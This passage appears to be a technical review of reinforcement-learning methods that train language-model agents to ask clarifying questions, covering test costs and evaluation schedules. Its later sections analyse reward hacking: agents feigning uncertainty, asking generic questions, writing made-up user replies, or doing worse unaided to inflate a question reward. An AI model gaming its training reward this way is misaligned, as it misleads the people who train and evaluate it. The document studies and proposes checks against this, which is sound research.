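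Many questions from both models still obtained nothing useful. Only about 37 per cent asked for information that the full description contained and the short one lacked. The others asked for information already in the short description or for details that the simulated user did not have.

Removing the reward for answerable questions lowered CLARITI's success rate to 24.4 per cent, barely above the rate with no questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the coding agent by cluttering its input, but something else about the questions must have changed as well. The share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3 to 34.1 per cent, and GPT-5 nano had a success rate of 29.6 per cent with almost the same share, 33.9 per cent.

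### When poor questions and unused answers hide each other

In these experiments, a separate model acts on the replies, so the quality of the questions is easy to isolate. But in ordinary training, one agent both asks the questions and uses the answers. Zou and colleagues divide that agent's work into action selection (choosing what to ask) and belief tracking (updating its view of the task after a reply). In information self-locking, both stay weak because weakness in each keeps the other from improving.

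In the flight example, suppose the agent books the early flight by default and acts on the deadline only one time in ten. Asking then raises its expected score from 0.70 to 0.73, so training only slightly reinforces asking.

Zou and colleagues tested whether the agent's poor use of answers was hiding the value of its questions. They kept the questions and replies fixed and changed only how the agent's beliefs were updated. When a hand-written rule or a stronger model did the updating, episodes with more informative questions earned clearly higher rewards. The link was weak when the agent did its own updating, so the agent had asked useful questions but failed to use the answers well.

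Zou and colleagues also replaced every reply from a simulated patient with the word "Unknown". This lowered the agent's diagnostic score by 10.75 points before training (from 41.25 to 30.50) and by 5.50 points after it (from 61.00 to 55.50). They interpret the smaller drop as evidence that training had taught the agent to rely less on what patients told it. The smaller drop could also mean that the agent had become better at diagnosis and needed the replies less, since its score without them rose by 25 points. A measure of how firmly the agent kept to its initial judgement rose from 78.7 to 92.8, but an agent with better initial judgements would keep to them too. The experiment with fixed questions is stronger evidence because it varies only the use of the answers.

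AREW labels questions and belief updates separately. A question gets +1 if the reply revealed something new and −1 if it did not. An update gets +1 if the agent's stated confidence in the correct answer rose and −1 if it fell. Within each episode, the steps with a positive label split a bonus of λ, and the steps with a negative label split a penalty of the same size. For example, a successful episode might have an advantage of +0.58 and contain one informative question and one uninformative one. With λ = 0.2, the informative question's advantage rises to +0.78 and the other's falls to +0.38. The final reward stays the same, and an episode whose labels are all positive or all negative gets no adjustment.

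AREW did better than ordinary training in 27 of 28 comparisons. The table gives average test scores for two tasks. In one, the agent infers what a user values by asking which of two items the user prefers. The other is a harder set of troubleshooting problems, in which the agent finds the cause of a fault.

| Task and model | Ordinary training | Labels for questions only | Labels for questions and updates |
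|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, Qwen2.5-7B | 18.3 | 32.0 | 80.3 |
| Preferences, Llama-3.1-8B | 11.0 | 73.0 | 77.7 |
| Troubleshooting, Qwen2.5-7B | 21.3 | 36.0 | 42.3 |
| Troubleshooting, Llama-3.1-8B | 31.0 | 42.0 | 49.0 |

Both models scored poorly on the preference task after ordinary training, but apparently for different reasons. Training with labels for only the questions fixed most of Llama's problem, while Qwen improved greatly only when training also addressed how it used the answers.

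Some of the smaller gains may be noise. Zou and colleagues tested AREW with a share of the labels reversed at random. When half are wrong, the labels contain no information, and their theory predicts no benefit. Qwen nevertheless scored 30.3 on the preference task, compared with 18.3 under ordinary training. With 10, 20 and 30 per cent reversed, it scored 40.0, 65.0 and 31.3. The rise from 18.3 to 80.3 is larger than these swings, but the rise to 32.0 from labelling questions alone is not. Any question that brings in new information is also labelled a success, so a question about airlines would get the same +1 as a question about the deadline.

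## What each test costs during reinforcement learning

Running all four tests on every question would greatly increase the compute needed for training. The action-change and result-likelihood tests only require scoring text, but the paired-continuation test requires the agent and the simulated user to play out the rest of an episode several times. The uncertainty-tracking test requires new attempts at a fixed set of tasks, during which the agent can't ask questions.

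| Test | Added computation | Required access | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-change | Two scoring passes per reply | The policy's token probabilities | The placeholder and the length of the action |
| Result-likelihood | Two scoring passes per question | The correct result or the hidden goal, and a model's token probabilities | Misleading replies and mistakes by the scoring model |
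| Paired-continuation | Several continuations with the question and several without, including user replies | An environment that can restart from the same history and hidden goal, and a final score | Chance differences between continuations |
| Uncertainty-tracking | Several unaided attempts per task, and at least one with asking allowed | A final score and a way to disable asking | Too few attempts per task |

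Repeating a likelihood test doesn't reduce its error, because scoring the same text again gives the same number. The other two tests become more accurate with repetition, but each repetition requires more attempts.

### Scoring passes

A model runs its network once for every token it writes, but it can score all the tokens of an existing text in a single run. According to Kong and colleagues, InfoPO needs 2⌈N/B⌉ extra runs for a group of attempts, where N is the number of replies that need a score, B is the number the implementation processes at a time, and the brackets mean rounding up.

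In the customer-service tasks, each group has five attempts of up to 50 turns. The last turn gets no score, so at most 5 × 49 = 245 replies need a score. Processing them two at a time makes up to 123 batches, and each batch takes two runs, for a maximum of 246 runs. The UserRL tasks are shorter, with up to 16 turns, and process four replies at a time, so they need at most 38 runs. Long conversations use more memory, so B, the number of replies processed at once, is often small.

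If the agent writes 100 tokens per turn, generating five attempts of 50 turns takes 25,000 runs, compared with 246 for scoring. But each scoring run may process thousands of tokens of conversation, so it takes much longer than generating one token. InfoPO's training time averaged about 1.63 times the baseline and was generally below twice the baseline. This average doesn't isolate the time spent on scoring, because agents trained with InfoPO also took more turns early in training on two of the three sets of tasks, which would itself lengthen training.

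Some of this work may be avoidable. GRPO's update already uses the probability of each token the agent wrote, given the real history, so an implementation that saved those probabilities would need only the pass with the user's answer masked. The two histories are also identical up to that answer, so the model could process the shared part once.

The result-likelihood test takes a similar amount of computation per question. Li and colleagues allow up to three questions in each of five attempts, so one request needs at most 30 scorings. CIGAsk uses GRPO's frozen reference model as the scorer. GRPO already needs this model to keep the policy from changing too much, so the test doesn't require loading another one. Training the 7B agent took about 22 hours on eight H100 GPUs, and the 3B agent took about 10. Those times cover all of the reinforcement learning, so they don't show how long the test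 took.

Neither likelihood test needs more replies from the simulated user, which can save a lot of compute. In CLEAT, Huang and colleagues used one of their two H100s solely for the model that simulated users and judged results. A smaller simulator can reduce the compute needed, but one that is too small makes the trained agent worse. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 7B open model as the simulator, the trained agent's answer quality fell only from 0.795 to 0.783. With a 3B model it fell to 0.677, and the agent asked questions about only 46 per cent of ambiguous requests instead of 87 per cent.

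### Continuations that replace ordinary attempts

A training step might have 320 attempts with two questions in each. To test a question with two continuations in each branch, the trainer needs to generate only three, because the original attempt can serve as one of the continuations with the question. Testing all 640 questions takes 1,920 more continuations, six times the number of ordinary attempts. The added work is somewhat less than six times that of the ordinary attempts, because each continuation starts partway through an episode.

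CLEAT avoids most of this overhead by training the policy on the comparisons themselves. At each step, it takes 16 histories and runs five continuations from each. The policy proceeds freely in two of them, two begin with a question chosen with the help of a small predictor, and the last begins with a different question. This comes to 80 continuations per step, or 9,600 over the maximum of 120 steps. CLEAT uses another 320 to prepare the predictor before training and 80 to update it at the end, for a total of 10,000.

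These continuations can replace ordinary attempts because they also supply the rewards that GRPO-style training needs. Ordinary GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, whereas CLEAT compares the reward after a question with the average reward of the continuations that proceeded freely. The average of this difference over the continuations with that question is the question's estimated value, so the same rewards can be used for both training and measurement. In their comparisons, Huang and colleagues gave GRPO the same number of continuations per history. Only the 400 continuations at the start and end, 4 per cent of the total, are not used to train the policy.

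The trainer has to correct for having chosen some of the questions. Suppose that, in the flight example, the policy would proceed 80 per cent of the time, ask for the deadline 10 per cent of the time and ask about airlines 10 per cent of the time. If CLEAT runs two continuations that proceed freely, two with the deadline question and one with the airline question, counting them equally would give the deadline question 40 per cent of the weight in the update. CLEAT instead averages the continuations for each option and multiplies the average by

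(policy's probability of choosing the option) / (probability that the sampler includes it).

When there are only two candidate questions, the sampler always includes both, so the weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. With CLEAT's settings, no weight can exceed 1.25, so the correction can't greatly magnify one lucky result.

Huang and colleagues also trained a version of GRPO that chose from the same list of questions, with the same five continuations per history. It scored 44.8 per cent on travel planning and 70.0 per cent on judging whether instructions were complete, while CLEAT trained without the predictor's guidance scored 56.2 and 79.0 per cent. GRPO did better on requests with false premises, scoring 59.2 per cent against CLEAT's 57.3. Paired comparisons can therefore replace ordinary attempts without generally making the agent worse. Some of CLEAT's advantage may come from the predictor,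 which still chose questions during testing.

### Comparisons already in a group

A GRPO group may already contain attempts that asked a question and attempts that did not, so comparing their rewards takes almost no extra computation. The comparison is fair if all the attempts start from the same history and hidden goal and the agent then chooses at random whether to ask or proceed, because chance alone decides which attempts include the question.

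The version of GRPO with a list of questions meets these conditions. At each history, the policy makes five independent choices between proceeding and asking one of the listed questions. If two attempts ask for the deadline and three proceed, the average reward of the two minus the average reward of the three is an unbiased estimate of the question's value for that history and user.

Agents often write out their reasoning before choosing whether to ask, which can make the comparison unfair. Suppose the agent reasons carefully in half its attempts and carelessly in the rest. It succeeds in 90 per cent of the careful attempts and 50 per cent of the careless ones, whether or not it asks. It asks in 80 per cent of the careful attempts and 20 per cent of the careless ones.

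| Attempts | Share with careful reasoning | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Asked | 80% | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% |
| Did not ask | 20% | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58% |

The question adds nothing, although it appears to add 24 percentage points. This problem could affect an agent like CIGAsk, which is instructed to think before it asks or answers. The trainer could make the comparison fair again by copying the history after the reasoning and sampling the choice several times from there, but this would require new continuations.

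Later questions have a similar problem, because by the second question the attempts usually contain different messages and replies. Li and colleagues cite Michael Sullivan's result that GRPO with a final reward can credit individual steps only when attempts begin with identical text. They note that conversations with clarifying questions rarely meet this condition.

A group can also lack one of the two choices, asking or not asking. If the policy asks 10 per cent of the time, all five attempts will make the same choice in 59 per cent of groups. That share is 6 per cent if the policy asks half the time, and 90 per cent if it asks 2 per cent of the time. After supervised training and before reinforcement learning, the CIGAsk agent asked no questions on any of 1,952 test queries. Such an agent produces very few groups that could show whether asking helps.

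When groups do contain both choices, the trainer should calculate the difference within each group and then average the differences. Pooling all the attempts would bring back the error described earlier, in which agents seem to do worse after asking because they ask about harder requests. The average also gives most weight to histories where the agent was undecided, since those are the most likely to produce both choices. It may therefore be a poor measure of the value of questions that the agent almost always or almost never asks.

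### Testing a random sample

The trainer can also run the paired-continuation test on a random sample of questions. In a step with 640 questions and 320 ordinary attempts, testing 16 questions takes 48 new continuations, equal to 15 per cent of the number of ordinary attempts. The sample gives an estimate of the average value of the agent's questions, but not a score for each one.

The trainer should choose which questions to test before seeing how the episodes end. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time whether or not it asks, and the trainer tests questions only from failed episodes. If the trainer averages the original failure with one new continuation that includes the question, the expected success rate with the question is (0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.25, compared with 0.5 without it. The question appears to lower success by 25 percentage points even though it has no effect.

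Some questions may be worth testing at a higher rate, such as those the agent asks before buying a non-refundable ticket. The trainer could test half of these and 2 per cent of the others. To estimate the average for all questions, the trainer should then weight each tested question by the inverse of its selection rate, which is 2 for the purchase questions and 50 for the others.

A sample of the agent's questions can't include useful ones it failed to ask. To find those, the trainer has to select histories where the agent proceeded without asking, insert a question and compare the results. This is the only way to test an agent that has stopped asking questions altogether. CLEAT's list of up to six missing pieces of information is one source of questions to insert.

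### Predicting the value of a question

CLEAT uses its paired comparisons to train a small predictor with about 0.67 million adjustable parameters. The policy has 4 billion, about 6,000 times as many. A frozen copy of the original language model turns the last 1,536 tokens of the history and a possible question topic into lists of numbers. The predictor uses these and the number of turns left to estimate the topic's value. Once trained, it can rate every topic on the list without running any continuations, although the language model still has to process the history and each topic.

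The predictor has no access to the hidden goal. It is trained to minimise the squared difference between its estimates and the measured values, which pushes each estimate towards the average value for users who could have produced the same history. With enough examples, the prediction for the deadline question should approach 0.3.

But CLEAT gives the predictor at most 32 measured values to learn from per step, up to two from each history, and each value is very noisy. The predictor trains on these values for four passes and doesn't use examples from earlier steps, because they came from older versions of the policy. Leaving them out limits how much noise can average out.

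The predictor is also always one update behind the policy, because it learns from the current policy's continuations and then guides the choice of questions for the next version. After the last policy update, CLEAT runs five continuations from each of 16 new histories to bring the predictor up to date.

To test whether regular updates to the predictor matter, Huang and colleagues updated it only at the end of training. The agent's average score fell in all six settings, by between 1.27 percentage points (customer service for a telecoms company) and 6.70 (customer service for an airline). The smaller drops are within the variation between the three training runs for each version, but the drop in every setting supports regular updates.

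A predictor can help a trainer decide which questions to test, but it should not replace the tests. If it undervalues a type of question, the trainer may stop testing that type and never discover the error. CLEAT reduces this risk by choosing one question at each history without the predictor's guidance when at least two are available. A trainer could also set aside some paired comparisons and check the predictor against them.

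### When every attempt has the same outcome

A test based on outcomes can't show a difference between attempts in a group when they all succeed or all fail. The table shows the shares of such groups for each model, as Kong and colleagues found in the first phase of InfoPO's training, with five attempts per group.

| Tasks | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Five training environments from UserRL | 38.4% | 42.1% |
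| Collaborative programming | 31.3% | 34.5% |
| Customer service (τ²-Bench) | 76.3% | 81.2% |

The figures for customer service are probably high because it included many tasks that the models almost never completed. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on about 12 per cent of test tasks, averaged over the three types of customer service. If it had that chance on every training task, about 54 per cent of groups would have five failures. In fact, 76 per cent of groups had identical outcomes.

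Paired continuations would have the same problem. Suppose a question raises the chance of success from 5 to 15 per cent. With two continuations in each branch, all four will fail 65 per cent of the time, and the question's estimated value will then be zero even though it triples the chance of success.

If the agent succeeds five times without asking, it probably didn't need to ask. If it fails five times, a question might still help, because the agent may have lacked information that the user could supply. The agent may even be able to do the task alone, since five failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 45 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

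The likelihood tests still produce scores in these groups. The action-change test can show that the agent used an answer in an episode that failed. The result-likelihood test can show that the answer pointed to the correct result, if that result is known. Neither test shows that asking improved the agent's chance of success, so a trainer still has to run outcome tests once the agent succeeds more often. Until then, the trainer could use easier tasks or give partial credit for completed steps.

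### A possible schedule

The following schedule is inferred from these costs and has not been tested as a whole. It assumes that each training step has 64 tasks, with five attempts per task and two questions per attempt, so fifty steps contain 16,000 ordinary attempts and 32,000 questions.

| When | What to run | New attempts or continuations in 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| On every question | Action-change test, and result-likelihood test if the correct result is known | None |
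| In every suitable group | Comparison of attempts that asked with attempts that did not | None |
| On a random sample at each step | Paired-continuation test on eight questions and on four histories where the agent proceeded | 2,000 |
| At a checkpoint every 50 steps | Uncertainty-tracking test on 200 fixed tasks | 1,800 |

For each of the eight questions, the original attempt supplies one continuation, so the trainer generates three more. For each of the four histories without a question, it generates four, two with an inserted question and two without. The total is 8 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 40 new continuations per step. The trainer should block the tested question in the branch without it. Because blocking changes how the policy behaves, these continuations should not train the policy, and the compute they use adds to that of ordinary attempts.

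After 50 steps, the sample contains 400 questions. Under the assumptions used earlier for paired tests, the standard error of their average value is about 0.029, and about 0.041 for the 200 inserted questions. These averages cover 50 versions of the policy, so brief changes will not show up in them. Testing more questions per step would reveal changes sooner but take more compute.

At each checkpoint, the agent makes eight unaided attempts at every task. The trainer uses four to sort the tasks into groups by difficulty and the other four to measure the success rate in each group. The agent then makes one more attempt with asking allowed, to show whether it asks. If there are four groups of 50 tasks, the standard error of each group's asking rate is at most 7 percentage points, so the trainer can detect only large changes in when the agent asks.

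The sample and the checkpoints add 3,800 attempts or continuations, or about 24 per cent of the ordinary number. Scoring could add as much or more. InfoPO had an average overhead of 63 per cent, but it scores replies from tools as well as from users. If questions to the user make up a fifth of the scored turns, and the overhead comes entirely from scoring and is proportional to the number of turns scored, the action-change test would add about 13 per cent. The result-likelihood test might add as much again. Under these assumptions, the whole schedule would increase the resources needed for training by about half. A trainer who wants to monitor the agent without scoring every question could avoid most of the scoring overhead by running the likelihood tests on a sample too.

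The schedule should also change during training. While most groups have identical outcomes, the paired tests will mostly return zero, so the trainer could postpone them or run them on easier tasks. Later, if the agent asks fewer questions, the trainer should move more of the sample to histories where the agent proceeded without asking, because any useful questions it has stopped asking would be found there.

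## What happens when a test becomes a training reward

A trainer who has a score for each question can add it to the reward to favour high-scoring questions directly. This is most tempting when every attempt in a group has the same outcome, because the agent then learns nothing from the final reward. But training can raise the score without making the questions better. People often call this problem Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

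### Raising the score without better questions

An agent can raise its action-change score by repeating the user's words, asking broad questions that bring long replies, or appearing undecided before it asks.

Suppose the request mentions a breakfast meeting, which makes the early flight right with probability 0.95. In one attempt, the agent writes "A breakfast meeting probably means the early flight" and then asks for the deadline. The answer confirms the early flight. If we treat the booking as a single token, the question scores log(1/0.95) = 0.051. In another attempt, the agent writes "Either flight might suit" before asking the same question. That sentence stays in the policy's context when the answer is masked, so the policy might give each flight a probability of 0.5. The question would then score log 2 = 0.693 for the same answer.

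Both attempts end with the right booking and the same final reward, but the evasive one earns a higher information reward. Over many tasks, this could teach the agent to delay making inferences until the user has replied. This prediction follows from the formula, but Kong and colleagues did not test it.

CIGAsk scores the correct answer with a frozen model, so training can't change that model's probabilities directly. But the agent writes part of the history that the frozen model reads, so an evasive sentence could lower its starting probability too. This kind of reward could also favour asking for facts that the agent could look up. If the agent finds the deadline in the user's calendar first, the frozen model already gives the early flight a probability of 1, and a question earns nothing. If the agent asks without looking, a confirming answer earns 0.357.

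### InfoPO's gate

InfoPO adds its information score to the task reward and weakens it when outcomes within a group differ. The advantage for each token is

A = A_task + β g A_info, with g = 1 / (1 + exp(s/T)),

where s is the standard deviation of the task rewards in the group, and β and T are settings. The factor g is the gate. It equals 0.5 when all outcomes are the same and falls as they spread out. The table gives the weight βg for groups of five attempts with rewards of 0 or 1, using the published settings for two sets of tasks.

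| Successes in five attempts | UserRL tasks (β = 0.5, T = 0.5) | Customer service (β = 0.1, T = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.155 | 0.00003 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.136 | 0.00001 |

In customer service, the gate works almost like a switch, and the information reward matters only when all five attempts have the same outcome. In the UserRL tasks, the information reward always keeps more than half of its weight.

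The gate also treats five successes the same as five failures. If the agent succeeds every time without needing to ask, the task reward has no effect and the information score alone determines which turns training favours. A small penalty for each question would help, because successful attempts with questions would then earn less than those without.

Kong and colleagues trained versions of InfoPO with parts removed and averaged 13 scores from three sets of tasks.

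| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.267 | 0.326 |
| Information reward without the task reward | 0.312 | 0.319 |
| Both rewards, no gate | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| Strongest other training method | 0.410 | 0.416 |
| Both rewards, with the gate | 0.455 | 0.481 |

The 7B model improved a little when trained on the information reward alone, while the 4B model ended slightly below where it started. Without the gate, the 7B model fell just short of the best competing method. The averages mix different scales, and one task, with scores near 1.9, accounts for about a third of the 7B model's average of 0.455. Without that task, the averages are 0.335 for the full method, 0.283 without the gate and 0.217 without the task reward, so the order stays the same.

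None of these versions removes only the information reward, so the comparison with task reward alone relies on other training methods, which differ from InfoPO in more than one way. Performance was stable when the weight of the information reward, β, was between 0.1 and 0.5, but dropped markedly at 2.0, which the researchers attribute to too much information seeking.

### A check for exploitation

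Kong and colleagues also checked whether the agent had learned to ask broad questions to raise its score. They called a question targeted if it asked for at least one item the task needs, such as an order number, and generic if it was an opener like "Could you tell me more?" They then looked at the 10% of turns with the highest information scores.

| Measure | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
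| Targeted questions among the top-scoring turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the top-scoring turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Mean score of targeted questions | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Mean score of generic questions | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Correlation between response length and score | 0.157 | 0.352 |
| Average turns per episode | 10.4 | 13.5 |

Without the gate, generic questions earned more than targeted ones and episodes grew longer. Exploiting the score is therefore a problem in practice, and the gate reduced it. When responses were of similar length, targeted questions scored 0.319 higher than generic ones if the gate was used and 0.055 lower if it wasn't.

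The check covers only one way of exploiting the score. A question counts as targeted if it names a relevant item, even if the agent already has the information or could have inferred it. An agent that pretended to be undecided and then asked for the arrival deadline would pass.

### CIGAsk's two rewards

Li and colleagues combine the reward for answer quality with two others. Each question earns 0.3 times its clipped information gain, which ranges from −0.15 to +0.6. The episode earns a bonus or penalty that depends on whether annotators labelled the request ambiguous.

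| Request | Agent asked at least once | Agent did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The agent is readier to ask because not asking on a clear request earns zero instead of a bonus. If a request is ambiguous with probability p, asking earns 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p) on average and not asking earns −0.3p, so by this reward alone the agent should ask when p is above one third. If not asking on a clear request earned +0.3, the threshold would be one half. GRPO's rescaling weakens this effect because all attempts in a group share the same label. When only the bonus varies within a group, the gap of 0.6 between the better and worse choice on an ambiguous request produces the same advantages as the gap of 0.3 on a clear one.

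The label supplies information about questions that the agent did not ask. Counterfactual Information Gain scores a question by removing its reply, so an attempt without a question gets no score, and the agent isn't penalized for not asking. CIGAsk also rescales each gain by subtracting the average gain of the questions in the group. If the group contains only one question, its gain equals the average, so the result is zero however useful the question was. The information reward therefore compares questions only with one another and can't show whether asking was better than answering immediately.

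This explains much of what happened when the researchers removed each reward from the 7B agent. Answer quality here again means word overlap with the correct answer.

| Rewards added to answer quality | Answer quality | Quality when the agent asked | Asked on ambiguous requests | Asked on clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Label only | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
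| Information gain only | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The label accounts for most of the asking. Each reward raised answer quality on its own, and together they raised it most. The third column is a less reliable measure of question quality because the four agents asked about different requests.

An agent can also exploit a label bonus, because any question earns it. At 3B, agents learned to ask at similar rates with and without the information reward. Without it, they learned when a question would earn the bonus, but answer quality in episodes with a question fell to near zero. At 7B, training without the label bonus roughly doubled the failure rate among questions. In the most common failures, the agent wrote both a question and a made-up reply, or restated the request without asking anything.

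Only about 16 per cent of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. With asking rates of 87 per cent for ambiguous requests and 26 per cent for clear ones, the agent would ask about 14 of the 16 ambiguous requests in every 100 and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so about three in five of the requests it asked about would be clear. The rewards do not always lead to this. When Li and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma-2-9B, the agent asked about 81.3 per cent of ambiguous requests and only 3.1 per cent of clear ones, with an answer quality of 0.774.

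Answer quality varied with the size of the bonus in a way that is hard to explain. It was 0.736 with no bonus, 0.702 with a bonus of 0.1, 0.795 with 0.3 and 0.703 with 0.5. A small bonus did worse than none, which suggests that chance variation between training runs may be large, and each figure comes from a single random seed. The researchers say they chose 0.3 because of this comparison, which used the same requests as their main results, so the headline figure may be somewhat optimistic.

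The label is also a limited guide to when an agent should ask, because annotators judge the request, while the value of a question depends on the agent. An agent that correctly infers the missing year from earlier conversation still loses 0.3 for not asking. Li and colleagues suggest replacing the labels with an estimate based on how much the model's sampled responses vary. That would remove the need for annotators but introduce errors from the uncertainty measure.

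### Using a prediction to choose what to compare

During training, CLEAT uses its predictor only to choose which questions to try out. The policy's reward comes from what happened in the continuations. Huang and colleagues choose a question z with probability proportional to

p(z) exp(f(z)),

where f(z) is the predicted value and p(z) is mostly the policy's own preference, with a small share spread evenly over all questions. Suppose there are six questions with equal p, and the predictor gives the deadline question 0.3 and the others 0. The chance of choosing the deadline question for the guided comparison rises from 16.7 to 21.3 per cent. A wrong prediction can waste continuations, but it doesn't earn the agent anything.

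The measured difference between asking and proceeding would be a poor reward, because the agent could increase it by doing worse when it does not ask. Suppose the agent asks half the time, scoring 1.0 when it asks and 0.7 when it does not, for an average of 0.85. If it becomes worse at booking unaided and scores only 0.5 without asking, its average falls to 0.75. But a bonus equal to the difference, given whenever the agent asks, would rise on average from 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

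CLEAT also subtracts the score without the question, but only as a reference point for the update. Huang and colleagues prove that this reference point cancels out on average once they correct for how often each option appears in training, so the expected update at a given history is the one that raises the ordinary task score. Their proof leaves out the limit on the size of each update and the penalty for moving far from the original model, which are both standard parts of the training method.

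With Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings tested. It beat the next best method by 13.2 percentage points on travel planning and by 6.5 on judging whether instructions were complete. Some other leads were small. On telecoms customer service, CLEAT scored 24.9 per cent and GRPO 24.2, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs.

The next table shows how changing one part of CLEAT affected scores in six settings. The last row gives the best result of any competing method. Scores are averages over three runs, on a scale of 0 to 100.

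| Version | Travel | Puzzle game | Airline | Shop | Telecoms | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CLEAT | 63.7 | 29.8 | 35.0 | 32.5 | 24.9 | 61.3 |
| Predictor frozen during policy training | 61.8 | 27.2 | 28.3 | 30.0 | 23.7 | 59.3 |
| Choice guided by information gain | 61.0 | 28.5 | 23.3 | 31.7 | 20.8 | 58.0 |
| Choice not guided | 56.2 | 26.1 | 26.7 | 30.5 | 22.8 | 57.3 |
| Predictor removed after training | 59.5 | 28.9 | 28.9 | 28.5 | 24.5 | 59.1 |
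| Best competing method | 50.5 | 29.0 | 33.3 | 30.0 | 24.2 | 60.2 |

A poor measure can harm training even when it is used only to choose which questions to try. In the airline and telecoms settings, guiding that choice by information gain did worse than no guidance.

The fifth row isolates what the policy learned by removing the predictor, which normally keeps choosing the agent's questions after training. Without it, the agent still beat GRPO in five of the six settings, but it beat the best competing method only on travel and telecoms. Much of CLEAT's overall lead therefore depends on keeping the predictor in use.

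CLEAT also differs less from the other two methods in some settings. When a request has missing information or a false premise, CLEAT's task reward gives credit for resolving the problem as well as for a correct answer, so good clarification is part of the rewarded outcome.

### Comparisons as training examples

*CaRT* (Counterfactuals and Reasoning for Termination) teaches a model when to stop gathering information by fine-tuning it on pairs of nearly identical records. Stopping is the right decision in one record, but a small change makes it wrong in the other. The model also learns to write out the reasons for each decision.

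In the flight example, one record might contain the reply "I have to be there by noon", after which the agent should book. Its partner might contain "I have to be there for a meeting", after which the agent should ask when the meeting starts. Both records have the same number of questions and nearly the same wording, so a rule such as "stop after one question" would fail on one of them. To get both right, the model has to base its choice on whether the reply gives an arrival time.

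*CaRT* applies the method to medical diagnosis through conversation and to math problems. In both, it reports more efficient information gathering and higher success rates than other fine-tuning methods. Training on fixed examples gives the agent no score to inflate, but the examples don't change as the agent improves. An example that shows when one version should ask may be wrong for a later version that can infer the answer.

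### Reward or independent check

The case for using a test as a reward is strongest when the task reward gives little guidance. In their own experiments, Kong and colleagues got better results with an information reward than without one, as did Li and colleagues. Huang and colleagues got less favourable results when they trained Qwen3-4B with three methods that reward information: InfoPO, IGPO and the goal-based score of Deng and colleagues. Across ten settings, these methods beat plain GRPO in 14 of 30 comparisons. All three beat GRPO by 3.2 to 6.7 points on requests with missing information but did worse than GRPO on telecoms customer service.

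The researchers ran most of the competing methods themselves, and results for the same method can differ widely between teams. For travel planning with Qwen3-4B, Kong and colleagues report that training with InfoPO raised the score from 27.7 to 58.9 per cent. Huang and colleagues report a rise from 26.7 to only 35.4 per cent. The two teams used different simulated users, and other settings probably differed too. Neither post-training figure is a safe estimate of what another team would get.

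The choice of simulated user can affect an agent's score more than the training method does. In long customer-service tasks, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 as the simulated user raised the InfoPO agent's score by 0.042, from 0.173 to 0.215. The agent's lead over the best competing method was about 0.01. None of these three evaluations involved real users.

The trained models were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and the benefit may shrink in larger ones. On requests with missing information, CLEAT's lead over GRPO was 9.2 points with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 8.7 with 4 billion and 2.1 with 8 billion. The lead did not follow this pattern on requests with false premises, where it was 0.5, 2.6 and 2.5 points at the same sizes.

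Once a test is used as a reward, a rising score is also no longer good evidence that the agent asks better questions. The average information score rose during training in both InfoPO and CIGAsk, but this would happen whether the agent had learned to ask better questions or to inflate the score. A trainer who rewards one test therefore needs a second that plays no part in the reward, preferably one that the same tricks would not affect. For example, repeating the user's words can raise the action-change score, but it doesn't improve the outcome of a paired continuation. The trainer should run the second test on separate tasks and with a different simulated user. The trainer also should not use its results to choose settings, because picking the version that scores best gradually makes the second test a training target too.

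A trainer can reasonably use a likelihood score that takes little compute as the reward while many groups still have identical outcomes, and keep paired continuations as the check. CLEAT shows that paired outcomes can also train the policy without rewarding the difference between them, but a trainer who uses them this way should set aside fresh comparisons for evaluation.

The uncertainty-tracking test can detect an agent that has learned to appear undecided if the trainer records both the agent's unaided success rate and the probability it gives to the right action before it receives any answer. If that probability falls while unaided success stays the same, the agent is probably only presenting itself as uncertain. If both fall, the agent has stopped inferring information that it now gets by asking questions.
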